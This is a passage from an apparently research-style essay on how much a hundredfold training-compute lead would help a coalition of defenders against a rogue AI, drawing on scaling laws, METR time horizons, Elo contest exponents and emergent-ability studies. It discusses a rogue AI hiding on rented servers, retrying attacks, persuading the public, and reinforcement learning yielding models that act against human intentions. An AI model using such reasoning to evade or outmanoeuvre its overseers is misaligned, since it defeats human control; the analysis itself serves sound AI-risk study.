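This happened partly because models do worse with longer inputs and partly because of their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors a model saw in its past answers, the more likely it was to get the next one wrong. Larger models were just as prone to this, including some with more than 200 billion weights that easily handled a long record without errors. A model trained to predict text may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

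The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned in writing before answering each turn, as most leading models now do. The coalition and the rogue AI would presumably both use such models, so this objection to the formula is now much weaker.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers leading 2025 models could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, an eighteenfold difference, though the models were only 4 to 7 points apart on the ECI.

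On real software tasks, success falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Fogelson and colleagues report that in METR's data the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon. If steps were independent, it would be only 3.1 times as long (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8), and if mistakes led to more mistakes, the ratio would be smaller still. The decline is probably more gradual because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and because a model that runs its own code can notice and fix mistakes.

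Under METR's ratio, the odds of success fall by a factor of four whenever the task becomes five times as long. If the two models in the 500-step example keep their horizons of 69 and 141 steps, the rogue AI now completes the task 15% of the time and the coalition 25%. The coalition is less than twice as likely to succeed, compared with 13 times as likely under the simple formula. A 15% chance is also useful to an attacker that can keep trying. In ten independent attempts, the rogue AI would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, provided its failures didn't expose it.

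### Time horizon and compute

So far the horizons come from a formula for loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the relation to compute more directly. Their argument starts from two trends: between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and developers' compute both grew exponentially. They assume that better algorithms come mainly from experiments, which also need compute. Under that assumption, both trends can be steady only if the time horizon is a power of effective compute:

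time horizon = K·(A·C)^γ

C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and K and γ are constants. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI researchers will not speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

Estimating γ requires models that differ in compute but not in algorithms, which rules out comparing the leading models of different years. In figures collected by Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B (June 2024) has a time horizon of about 2 minutes, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) has one of 54 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking used only an estimated 1.4 times as much training compute, so nearly all of the difference in time horizon came from better methods.

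Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and estimated γ at about 0.45. At that value, ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and a hundred times makes it 8 times as long. If the rogue AI's model could complete hour-long tasks half the time, a coalition model with a hundred times the compute could complete eight-hour tasks half the time.

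The evidence is thin. There are 30 data points, and for most of them Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizon from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. A straight line on logarithmic axes fits the points reasonably well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though they level off somewhat at the top.

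Part of the levelling off could be because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same text, which was too little for the largest. After a correction for this, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within the families, and a curve that flattens as compute grows explained 97%. If the flattening is real, a hundredfold compute lead multiplies the horizon by less than 8 for large models. The biggest model in the comparison was trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the coalition's model at 10^26 is only a little beyond the data.

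Ho and colleagues provide a second estimate. They found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a nearly straight line with their capability scale. Combined with their slope for compute, this implies that a hundredfold increase in compute makes the horizon about 17 times as long. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points roughly doubled the time horizon when the index was launched, which implies a factor of about 12. These estimates are probably too high for a lead in compute alone, because they compare models of different dates, and the later models had more reinforcement learning on the kinds of task METR uses.

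All three figures are well above the doubling that follows from the loss. If horizons lengthen only because steps fail less often, an eightfold increase requires an eightfold fall in errors per step. The loss may understate the improvement because it averages over all tokens. Most tokens are easy for both models, so a moderate fall in the average could include a much larger fall on the few that determine whether a step succeeds. Stronger models may also be better at detecting their own mistakes, which the loss doesn't measure.

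With METR's ratio, an eightfold horizon also makes the odds of success on any given task about six times as good. If the rogue AI completes a task half the time, the coalition completes it 86% of the time, compared with 65% for a doubled horizon. The estimate of 8 rests on weak data, but it is the best available for the standard example because it comes from models that differ in little except compute.

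The coalition could also use some of its spare chips to let each copy work for longer, which is the effect AISI measured. This would give it a larger advantage than the ratio of training compute alone.

### Which gaps close in the long run?

A hundredfold lead gives the coalition a gap in every measure, but some of these gaps shrink as both sides get more compute. Fogelson and colleagues sort measures into two kinds. Let P(C) be a model's performance on some measure, where P is a smooth function that never falls as compute rises. Two developers start with the same effective compute C0. One multiplies it by a every year, and the other by a larger factor b. The measure is "meek" if

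P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0 as the number of years t grows

for every starting point and every b > a > 1. Otherwise it is "mighty". The first name alludes to the meek who inherit the earth, here the developers with small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues had already shown that the gap in loss closes in this way, and the new definitions extend the argument to any measure.

One theorem is that every measure with an upper limit is meek, including every benchmark scored from 0 to 100. If performance never falls as compute grows and can't pass a ceiling, it must approach some fixed value. Both developers' compute grows forever, so both approach the same value, though the slower one takes longer.

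For measures with no ceiling, a second theorem puts the boundary at log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If the measure grows regularly enough, it is meek exactly when P(C)/log log C tends to zero. After many years, the logarithms of the two developers' compute are close to t·log b and t·log a, so one is close to a fixed multiple of the other. Taking logarithms again turns the fixed multiple into a fixed difference, log(log b / log a). A measure that grows as log log C therefore keeps a constant gap, and the gap closes only for measures that grow more slowly.

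Hardly any useful measure without a ceiling grows as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when training compute C goes from 10^24 to 10^48 FLOP. The capability index, the number of nines and the time horizon grow much faster, so all three count as mighty.

These theorems assume that one developer's compute grows faster than the other's forever, so that the ratio between them increases without limit. In the standard example, the ratio stays at 100, so the natural logarithms of the two sides' compute always differ by ln 100, or about 4.6. The gap between the two sides is therefore also constant on any measure that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

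This moves the boundary to log C. With a fixed ratio, the gap is generally about 4.6 times the rate at which the measure rises with ln C. For measures that grow regularly, it closes whenever they grow more slowly than log C. On log log C, for example, the gap is ln(1 + 4.6/ln C), which is about 0.08 when the rogue AI has 10^24 FLOP and slowly shrinks to zero as C grows. A rival with a constant hundredth of the compute can therefore catch up on some measures that are mighty in Fogelson's sense.

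| Measure | Gap if the compute ratio keeps growing | Gap if the ratio stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, benchmark scores | closes | closes |
| log log C | settles at a constant | closes very slowly |
| Capability index | grows without limit | stays at about 18 points |
| Nines of reliability | grows without limit | stays at about 0.31 |
| Time horizon | grows, even as a ratio | stays at a ratio of about 8 to 1 |

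In the last row, the ratio stays at 8 to 1 while the difference in hours grows, from an hour against a working day to a month against eight months. Fogelson and colleagues' definition uses the difference, but the ratio may describe the advantage better.

The choice of measure should depend on the work. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same AI models. The first checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so eventually a cheap model serves this engineer almost as well as an expensive one. The second wants to give the model the longest job possible, and so will always benefit from a better model.

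The coalition would have jobs of both kinds. Checking its computers for a flaw it already knows about is like the first engineer's work, and extra training compute soon stops helping. Designing a new defence from scratch is more like the second's. The rogue AI would have both kinds too, but for some of its purposes it may need only a competent model. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of automating a phishing campaign and helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability, where much of the harm becomes possible once a model can do the job reliably. If the rogue AI's model succeeds at such a job 97% of the time, the coalition gains little from having one that would succeed 99% of the time.

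### Persuasion and paid work

Benchmark and time-horizon tasks still differ quite a bit from what people use models for. In a few experiments, more training compute led to fairly small increases in models' effects on people's opinions and work.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Each tenfold increase in training compute made a model more persuasive by about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, so a hundredfold lead would move the average person about 3 points further. Post-training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%. Both require far less than a hundredfold increase in compute, so a rogue AI that wanted to sway the public could make up for much of its disadvantage.

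In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with help from one of 13 models or from none. With each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute. If the trend holds, a hundredfold compute lead would make translators about 25% faster and raise their earnings per minute by about 35%.

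A translator still has to read, judge and correct the text, which limits how much a better model can help. The coalition's models and the rogue AI would often work without human help, so the returns there could be larger. But in Merali's later experiment, with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, newer models saved less time on tasks that required the AI to use tools over several steps than on plain analysis. A rogue AI's work would look more like the tool-using tasks, which gives some reason to doubt that its returns would be larger.

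## How often does the side with more compute win a direct contest?

A program with a hundred times its opponent's training compute wins about 99.7% of its games in the board game Hex and about 93% in Connect Four. A hundredfold increase in training compute lowers a language model's total loss by only about 5%. A small lead can still win nearly every game if it is consistent, because a game measures which player is better, not by how much.

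### Elo ratings and the contest exponent

Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Every player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result when they meet:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first player's rating minus the second's, and E is the first player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The expected score is 50% when the ratings are equal, 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

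The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In a game without draws, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

Elo is a special case of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ:

chance that A beats B = γA / (γA + γB)

Fogelson and colleagues compare a contest to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength, and one draw decides the winner. A player with three tickets beats a player with one 75% of the time. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength, plus a constant that doesn't affect predictions.

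Now suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that a program's rating rises by G points whenever its training compute grows tenfold. A side with r times the compute then has a rating G·log10(r) points higher, so its odds of winning are

10^(G·log10(r)/400) = r^(G/400)

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses this relation to predict game results from compute. The odds of winning equal the compute ratio raised to the contest exponent k, which is G/400. A hundredfold compute lead gives odds of 100 to 1 if k is 1, and 10 to 1 if k is 0.5.

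### Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studies Hex, a game in which players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because the board is easy to resize. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. The smallest network had a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and played them against each other. Each pair played 1,024 games, with each side moving first in half of them.

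Jones then looked at the best rating any program reached with a given amount of compute. Programs played at random with very little compute and perfectly with enough, and the amount needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each step up in board size. Between these extremes, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, regardless of board size.

That slope makes k equal to 1.25. A tenfold lead gives odds of about 18 to 1, or a win rate of 95%. A hundredfold lead gives odds of 316 to 1, or 99.7%, so the weaker program would win about three of its 1,024 games.

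Jones offers a rule of thumb that a program with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros point out that this corresponds to a k of exactly 1, while Jones's data suggest about 1.3. The difference is small at a compute ratio of 2 to 1, where the measured k of 1.25 predicts a 70% win rate. At 100 to 1, the rule of thumb predicts that the program with less compute wins one game in 101, about three times as often as a k of 1.25 predicts.

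### Other games

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They rated more than 2,000 programs. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, less than half the value for Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why it was lower. The games differ, and Jones made his larger networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed.

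*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher in chess and 246 points higher in Go. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go.

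The compute in these records is what each program used during play, mostly to look further ahead, not training compute. Later programs also had better algorithms, so the slopes probably include some gains that came from software rather than faster machines. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer could have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points, which would make k 0.5.

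Researchers at Google DeepMind applied the method to single-player video games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They had pairs of agents play the same levels separately and gave the win to the agent with the higher score. The agents never interacted, so the ratings measure how well each agent does a task, which is a little different from whether it would defeat another agent.

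| Game | Compute | Elo per tenfold | k | Wins at 2 to 1 | Wins at 10 to 1 | Wins at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | training | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Go | playing | 246 | 0.62 | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Chess | playing | 242 | 0.61 | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Starpilot (video game) | training | 241 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| Craftax (video game) | training | 224 | 0.56 | 60% | 78% | 93% |
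| Connect Four, Pentago | training | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 93% |

Apart from Hex, the exponents are very close together. This may be a coincidence, because the chess and Go figures measure a different kind of compute from the others. The gap between Hex and the other games is larger than it looks in the last column. When one side has 100 times the compute, the weaker side wins one game in 317 at Hex and one in 14 at Connect Four.

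### Why small improvements win games

Returns to compute diminish steeply in all of these games. If a Hex program gains 500 rating points by going from 10 units of compute to 100, gaining the next 500 takes another 900 units. But the opponent faces the same diminishing returns, so a program with 100 times as much compute as its opponent would be rated 1,000 points higher. For comparison, the chess program Stockfish was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had ever reached, as of 2021.

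A sprinter who is 3% faster than a rival wins nearly all their races, because the margin is larger than the usual variation in either runner's times. Long contests also magnify small advantages. A side with a 55% chance of winning each independent round wins the majority of 101 rounds 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 rounds 99.9% of the time. Similarly, a board game gives a player who chooses slightly better moves many opportunities to benefit, although the moves aren't independent rounds.

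A fall in loss can't be converted directly into a win rate. Neumann and Gros measured their networks' loss on positions from a program that plays perfectly, and found that it poorly predicted how playing strength grew with network size. Halving the reducible loss could therefore correspond to a large exponent in one contest and a small one in another.

### Contests between language models

*ZeroSumEval* (2025) evaluates language models by having them compete with each other. To get a contest exponent from such competitions, researchers would need models that differ in compute and little else. A rough value also follows from the capability index of Ho and colleagues. Suppose two models attempt the same problem, and one of them wins if it succeeds and the other fails. Under the index's formula for benchmark scores, the odds in favour of the stronger model are

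e^(s·Δ)

where s is the benchmark's slope and Δ is the stronger model's lead on the index. The difficulty of the problem cancels out, which makes this another case of the Bradley–Terry model.

A hundredfold increase in compute adds about 18 index points. That lead gives the stronger model odds of about 4 to 1 on WeirdML and 44 to 1 on ARC-AGI, so it would win 81% and 98% of the decided contests. The corresponding values of k are about 0.3 and 0.8. These estimates depend on the uncertain 18-point figure, and they exclude ties, where both models solve a problem or both fail. When both models score above 99%, nearly every contest is a tie.

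### When the best attempt wins

Jones mentions a toy model, suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which k is exactly 1. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If the coalition draws 100 numbers and the rogue AI draws one, each of the 101 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the coalition wins 100 times in 101. Jones speculates that Hex may work a little like this, with each program choosing from a pool of strategies that grows with its compute.

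The same result appears in economics. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) describes a model of innovation in which firms run parallel experiments and the firm with the most valuable idea gets the patent. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the experiments.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measures AI agents against a system that makes independent attempts and keeps the best one. Such a system gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, worked on 14 open-ended problems with automatic scoring, using up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase at first, since they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than 400 on the pooled results.

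Agents at that stage do better if they start over. On a shape-packing problem, three separate sessions beat one long session with the same total number of tokens by 264 points, which is equivalent to having the better solution 82% of the time. Ten short sessions did worse than the single long one.

A coalition with a hundred times the compute for running models could make a hundred attempts at a task for every one made by an equally good model, and win 99% of such contests by using its best attempt. It would have to recognise which attempt was best, however, which is easy when a program scores every solution but much harder when the attempts are plans for defending a power grid.

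Compute used to run a model can also substitute for compute used to train it. In Jones's experiments on the 9×9 board, a program with ten times the training could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much search during the game. At that rate, a hundredfold lead in search is worth about as much as a fiftyfold lead in training.

### Ratios and differences

Economists arrived at the same rule while studying lobbying. Gordon Tullock assumed that the odds of winning a political favour equal the ratio of the two sides' spending raised to a power. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) extends the idea to wars, lawsuits and election campaigns. Economists call such a formula a contest success function. Tullock's power is the contest exponent, with money in place of compute.

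Jia and colleagues interpret the exponent as a measure of noise. When it is near zero, resources hardly affect who wins. As it grows, luck matters less, until the side with more resources always wins. Hirshleifer notes that the standard Lanchester equations of military combat assume this extreme case.

His alternative is a function of the difference between the two sides' resources:

chance that side 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−h·(C1 − C2)))

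C1 and C2 are the resources each side commits, and h sets how much a given difference between them affects the chance of winning. The next table compares the two functions with k = 0.6 and h = 0.04, which is one of Hirshleifer's illustrative values for h.

| Coalition's resources | Rogue AI's resources | Coalition wins, ratio form | Coalition wins, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 94% | 60% |
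| 100 | 1 | 94% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 94% | almost always |

In the difference form, a ratio of 100 to 1 doesn't determine the result, because the scale of the conflict also matters. A side with no resources still has some chance of success, whereas in the ratio form it loses everything to an opponent who commits any resources.

Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit a battle on open ground, with full information and weapons that stay effective throughout. The difference form is better when the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the stronger side gets tired or distracted. A rogue AI hiding on rented servers in several countries looks more like the second case.

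Both functions count only the resources each side commits. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference form, one side values the prize at 400 and the other values it at 100. The first side's best choice is to commit about 66 units, and the second's is to commit nothing and accept a 7% share.

Jia and colleagues show that the difference form turns into the ratio form if its inputs are the logarithms of the resources. This happens with Elo when ratings rise with the logarithm of compute. The ratio form is therefore a natural choice for training compute, since a model improves roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to train it. The difference form may be more suitable for the number of copies a side can run, which grows in proportion to its chips.

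### From games to conflicts

The exponents from games describe contests with fixed rules and equal starting positions, and in the board games both players see the whole board. None of the exponents comes from hacking or persuasion. The largest Hex runs used about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute in a 10^25 FLOP training run. The result is also very sensitive to k. With a compute advantage of 100 to 1, the coalition would win 61% of contests if k is 0.1 and 80% if k is 0.3.

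Estimating k from real conflicts is hard. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers can seldom observe how much effort each side made, and that the estimate is finite only if the weaker side sometimes wins. Neumann and Gros had the second problem even in Connect Four, where several of their programs never beat a perfect player and so received ratings of minus infinity.

Persuasion adds another complication because audiences start with opinions. Jia and colleagues describe a model in which a judge multiplies the prior odds by the odds from both sides' evidence. With a k of 0.6, a hundredfold compute lead gives the coalition odds of 16 to 1 from the evidence alone. If the judge started at 10 to 1 against the coalition, the coalition's chance of winning would be 61%. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't provide a value for k, because each person talked to one model and never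 heard two argue against each other.

Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. Jones points out that this assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. A rogue AI with an unusual strategy might do much better against the coalition than its general ability would predict.

More compute stops helping once both sides play perfectly. Two perfect Hex players each win when they move first, so they split their games evenly whatever the compute ratio.

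Draws weaken the advantage in a different way. In one function that Jia and colleagues discuss, a side has to outperform its opponent by a set margin to win:

chance that side 1 wins = r^k / (r^k + c)

Here r is the ratio of side 1's compute to side 2's, and c is greater than 1. If c is 10, evenly matched sides draw 82% of the time. With a k of 0.6, a coalition with a hundredfold lead would then win 61% of contests, draw 38% and lose fewer than 1%. The coalition would therefore succeed more than 99% of the time if a draw means that an attack failed, but only 61% of the time if a draw means that the rogue AI escaped.

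In many conflicts, one side also gets repeated chances and needs only one success. A rogue AI outmatched 100 to 1 in compute would need 220 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one win at the Hex exponent, and about nine at the Connect Four exponent. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a defender who notices a failed attack can fix the weakness it targeted. The coalition may instead be the side that needs only one success, for instance if finding the rogue AI's servers once is enough to shut it down.

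## Where do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss, index scores and time horizons all change gradually as training compute grows, but a threshold ability is nearly absent below some level of loss or compute and present above it. If the threshold lies between the rogue AI's model and the coalition's, a hundredfold lead can decide which side has the ability. If both models are above the threshold, the rogue AI has the ability however large the lead is.

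A threshold can lie in the scoring of a test, in the model itself, or in the world.

All-or-nothing marking creates a scoring threshold. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct sum, a model that gets 19 of 20 digits right scores zero, the same as a model that answers at random. The score rises sharply when the last errors disappear, although the model was improving all along.

A skill threshold arises when a network learns the skill abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle. In each version, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a long string add up to an odd or an even number. Its error on each version stayed level for a while and then dropped steeply.

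A task has a completion threshold if it does no harm until someone finishes it. For example, an attacker may know about a flaw in a program but be unable to write a working exploit, the code that uses the flaw to take control. A more generous test can remove a scoring threshold but not a completion threshold, because an exploit that almost works still doesn't let the attacker in.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

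The dispute began in 2022, when the best models were far weaker than today's. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding among the examples. If abilities appear like this, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models, and a developer may only find out what a model can do after training it.

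Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. In their main example, GPT-3 models seemed to learn addition and multiplication suddenly as they got larger when the researchers counted only exactly correct answers. The same models improved smoothly with size when the researchers instead measured how much of each answer was wrong.

An answer with L digits is like a task with L independent steps. A model that gets each digit right with probability p gets them all right with probability p^L, and the expected number of wrong digits is L·(1 − p). As p rises, the expected number of wrong digits falls linearly, but the chance of getting every digit right stays near zero until p is close to 1. The table shows this for a 20-digit answer.

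| Error rate per digit | Wrong digits per answer | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 20% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% |

If errors fell in proportion to reducible loss, each row would take about 88 times as much compute as the row above, using Hoffmann's exponent. Going from 1.2% to 60% would take nearly 700,000 times as much. That rise looks sharp on a chart, but a hundredfold lead in compute would cover only about one row of it. All-or-nothing marking can produce a large jump within a factor of 100 only if errors on the task fall much faster than the average loss.

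If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a government could track how many digits a model gets wrong and see the jump in correct answers coming. The jump would still matter, because many real tasks are also all-or-nothing.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found thresholds in performance that remained when the scoring method changed. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested copies saved throughout training on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes got about the same scores when they had the same loss. Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks. Scores on the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then gradually improved.

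To check whether the marking caused this, Du and colleagues rescored the exams with two smoother measures. The probability that the model gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model had learned any answers. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option can halve its average score, from 1.5 to 0.75, just by giving each option 25% instead.

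A government watching these exam scores would have had little warning, since neither the accuracy nor the probability of the right answer changed before the threshold. But the improvement after it was gradual, and a model slightly past the threshold was only slightly better than chance. The figure of 2.2 also applies to only one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so other developers can't use it as a warning level.

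### Many jumps in one smooth curve

A smooth loss curve and abrupt abilities could both be real. Michaud and colleagues suppose that a model learns separate skills and facts, each of which it either has or lacks. They call these quanta, after the packets of energy in Max Planck's physics. If we rank the quanta from the most often needed to the least, the theory assumes that the share of predictions that need quantum number k is proportional to

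k^(−(β+1))

for some positive β. With β at 0.4, a quantum ten times further down the list is about 25 times rarer. Training picks up the common ones first, because they reduce the loss most. If each quantum lowers the error by the same amount wherever it applies, the reducible loss after n quanta is proportional to the combined frequency of all those still missing. That sum is roughly proportional to n^(−β), so the loss follows a power law although every improvement in it is a small jump.

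In the puzzle experiment, Michaud and colleagues made some of the 500 versions much more common than others, with β set to 0.4. Networks that were larger or trained on more data learned more versions, roughly from most to least common. Average loss fell smoothly, while loss on each version dropped at a particular scale.

If the theory also holds for language models, a hundredfold lead may be worth more than it appears from the loss. Suppose the coalition uses its lead to train a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as much text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the bigger model has room for ten times as many quanta. The text is a tighter limit, because a model needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum in use, and the later quanta are rarer. Ten times the text is therefore enough for only 10^(1/(1+β)) times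 as many quanta, or about 5.6 times as many if β is 0.339, Hoffmann's exponent for the number of weights.

The coalition's model would then have five or six times as many skills as the rogue AI's, though its reducible loss would be only 44% lower. The extra skills have little effect on average loss because text rarely requires them. A dangerous ability might depend on one of these rare skills, or equally on a combination of common ones that both models have.

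The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the public Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which suggests that predicting those tokens draws on several quanta. An ability built from many quanta would also improve gradually, so the theory allows for both abrupt and smooth abilities, and we can't use it to predict which kind hacking is.

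### Luck and newer evidence

Some apparent thresholds may come from chance. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small models with different random starting weights. On some tasks, the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between. As the models got bigger, the share of successful copies grew steadily.

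Suppose a model scores either 5% or 95%, and a larger size raises the chance of the higher score from 20% to 60%. The average score rises from 23% to 59%, but a developer who trains one model of each size may see a jump from 5% to 95%, or no change. Since the largest models are too expensive to train many times, most published comparisons at that scale can't show whether a jump came from luck or a threshold. Because the outcome depends partly on luck, a rogue AI with slightly too little compute also has some chance of getting the ability.

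*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion to look for sudden changes with continuous measures. In small models, several of these measures changed abruptly at the same time, including word length and vocabulary growth. None of them is scored all-or-nothing, so the scoring can't explain the change. However, learning to produce words is very different from learning to break into a computer.

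Other recent work has moved away from asking whether a metric is continuous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that looks abrupt on a pass-or-fail test but gradual on a finer one should still count as emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer also depends on what the score shows about mastery of the task. Mastery seems the more useful question for a defender, because the share of attacks that work determines the damage. A falling number of wrong digits is still useful for forecasting.

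Open problems in mathematics are a large example of all-or-nothing tasks, because each stays open until someone completes a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to one of its models. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Each result took very roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute.

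For the people working on any one of those problems, the ability to solve it appeared suddenly. But the 4,000 problems differ in difficulty, so a slightly weaker model would presumably have solved somewhat fewer. Many separate thresholds can add up to a smooth total, as they do in the quantization theory. An average hacking score could hide thresholds in the same way, rising by a few points while one system, perhaps an important one, goes from safe to vulnerable.

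### Can loss predict when an ability will appear?

If an ability appeared at a known loss, the coalition could watch for it. OpenAI's loss figures of 22 November 2026 are the best public data for testing whether abilities appear this way at the frontier. Pachocki, who published them, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

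The next table combines scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index with some of these figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
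| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| A model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | |

The model in the last row has a loss 0.15 lower than GPT-4's, so the typical probability it gives to the correct token is about 16% higher. That small difference coincided with the change from a model that struggled with school mathematics to one that does important research. The scaling formulas predict a similar drop in loss, between 0.08 and 0.22, for a hundredfold increase in compute, although they describe other kinds of text. A gap in loss like the one between the coalition and the rogue AI could therefore contain a very important threshold.

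But the table doesn't show that the threshold is at a loss of 0.76. Only one model is known to have crossed it there, and that model was also trained with reinforcement learning and given time to reason. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but can't say which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

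The rows for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are a bigger problem for predicting abilities from loss. All three models have nearly the same loss, but their index scores differ by up to 22 points. On Epoch AI's version of the index, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 18 points, the same as the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in training compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

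This is the first of three drawbacks of loss that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists in his reply of 4 December. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, though o3 was the more capable model. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), summarises the other two. Developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flaws in some contributed to recent incidents.

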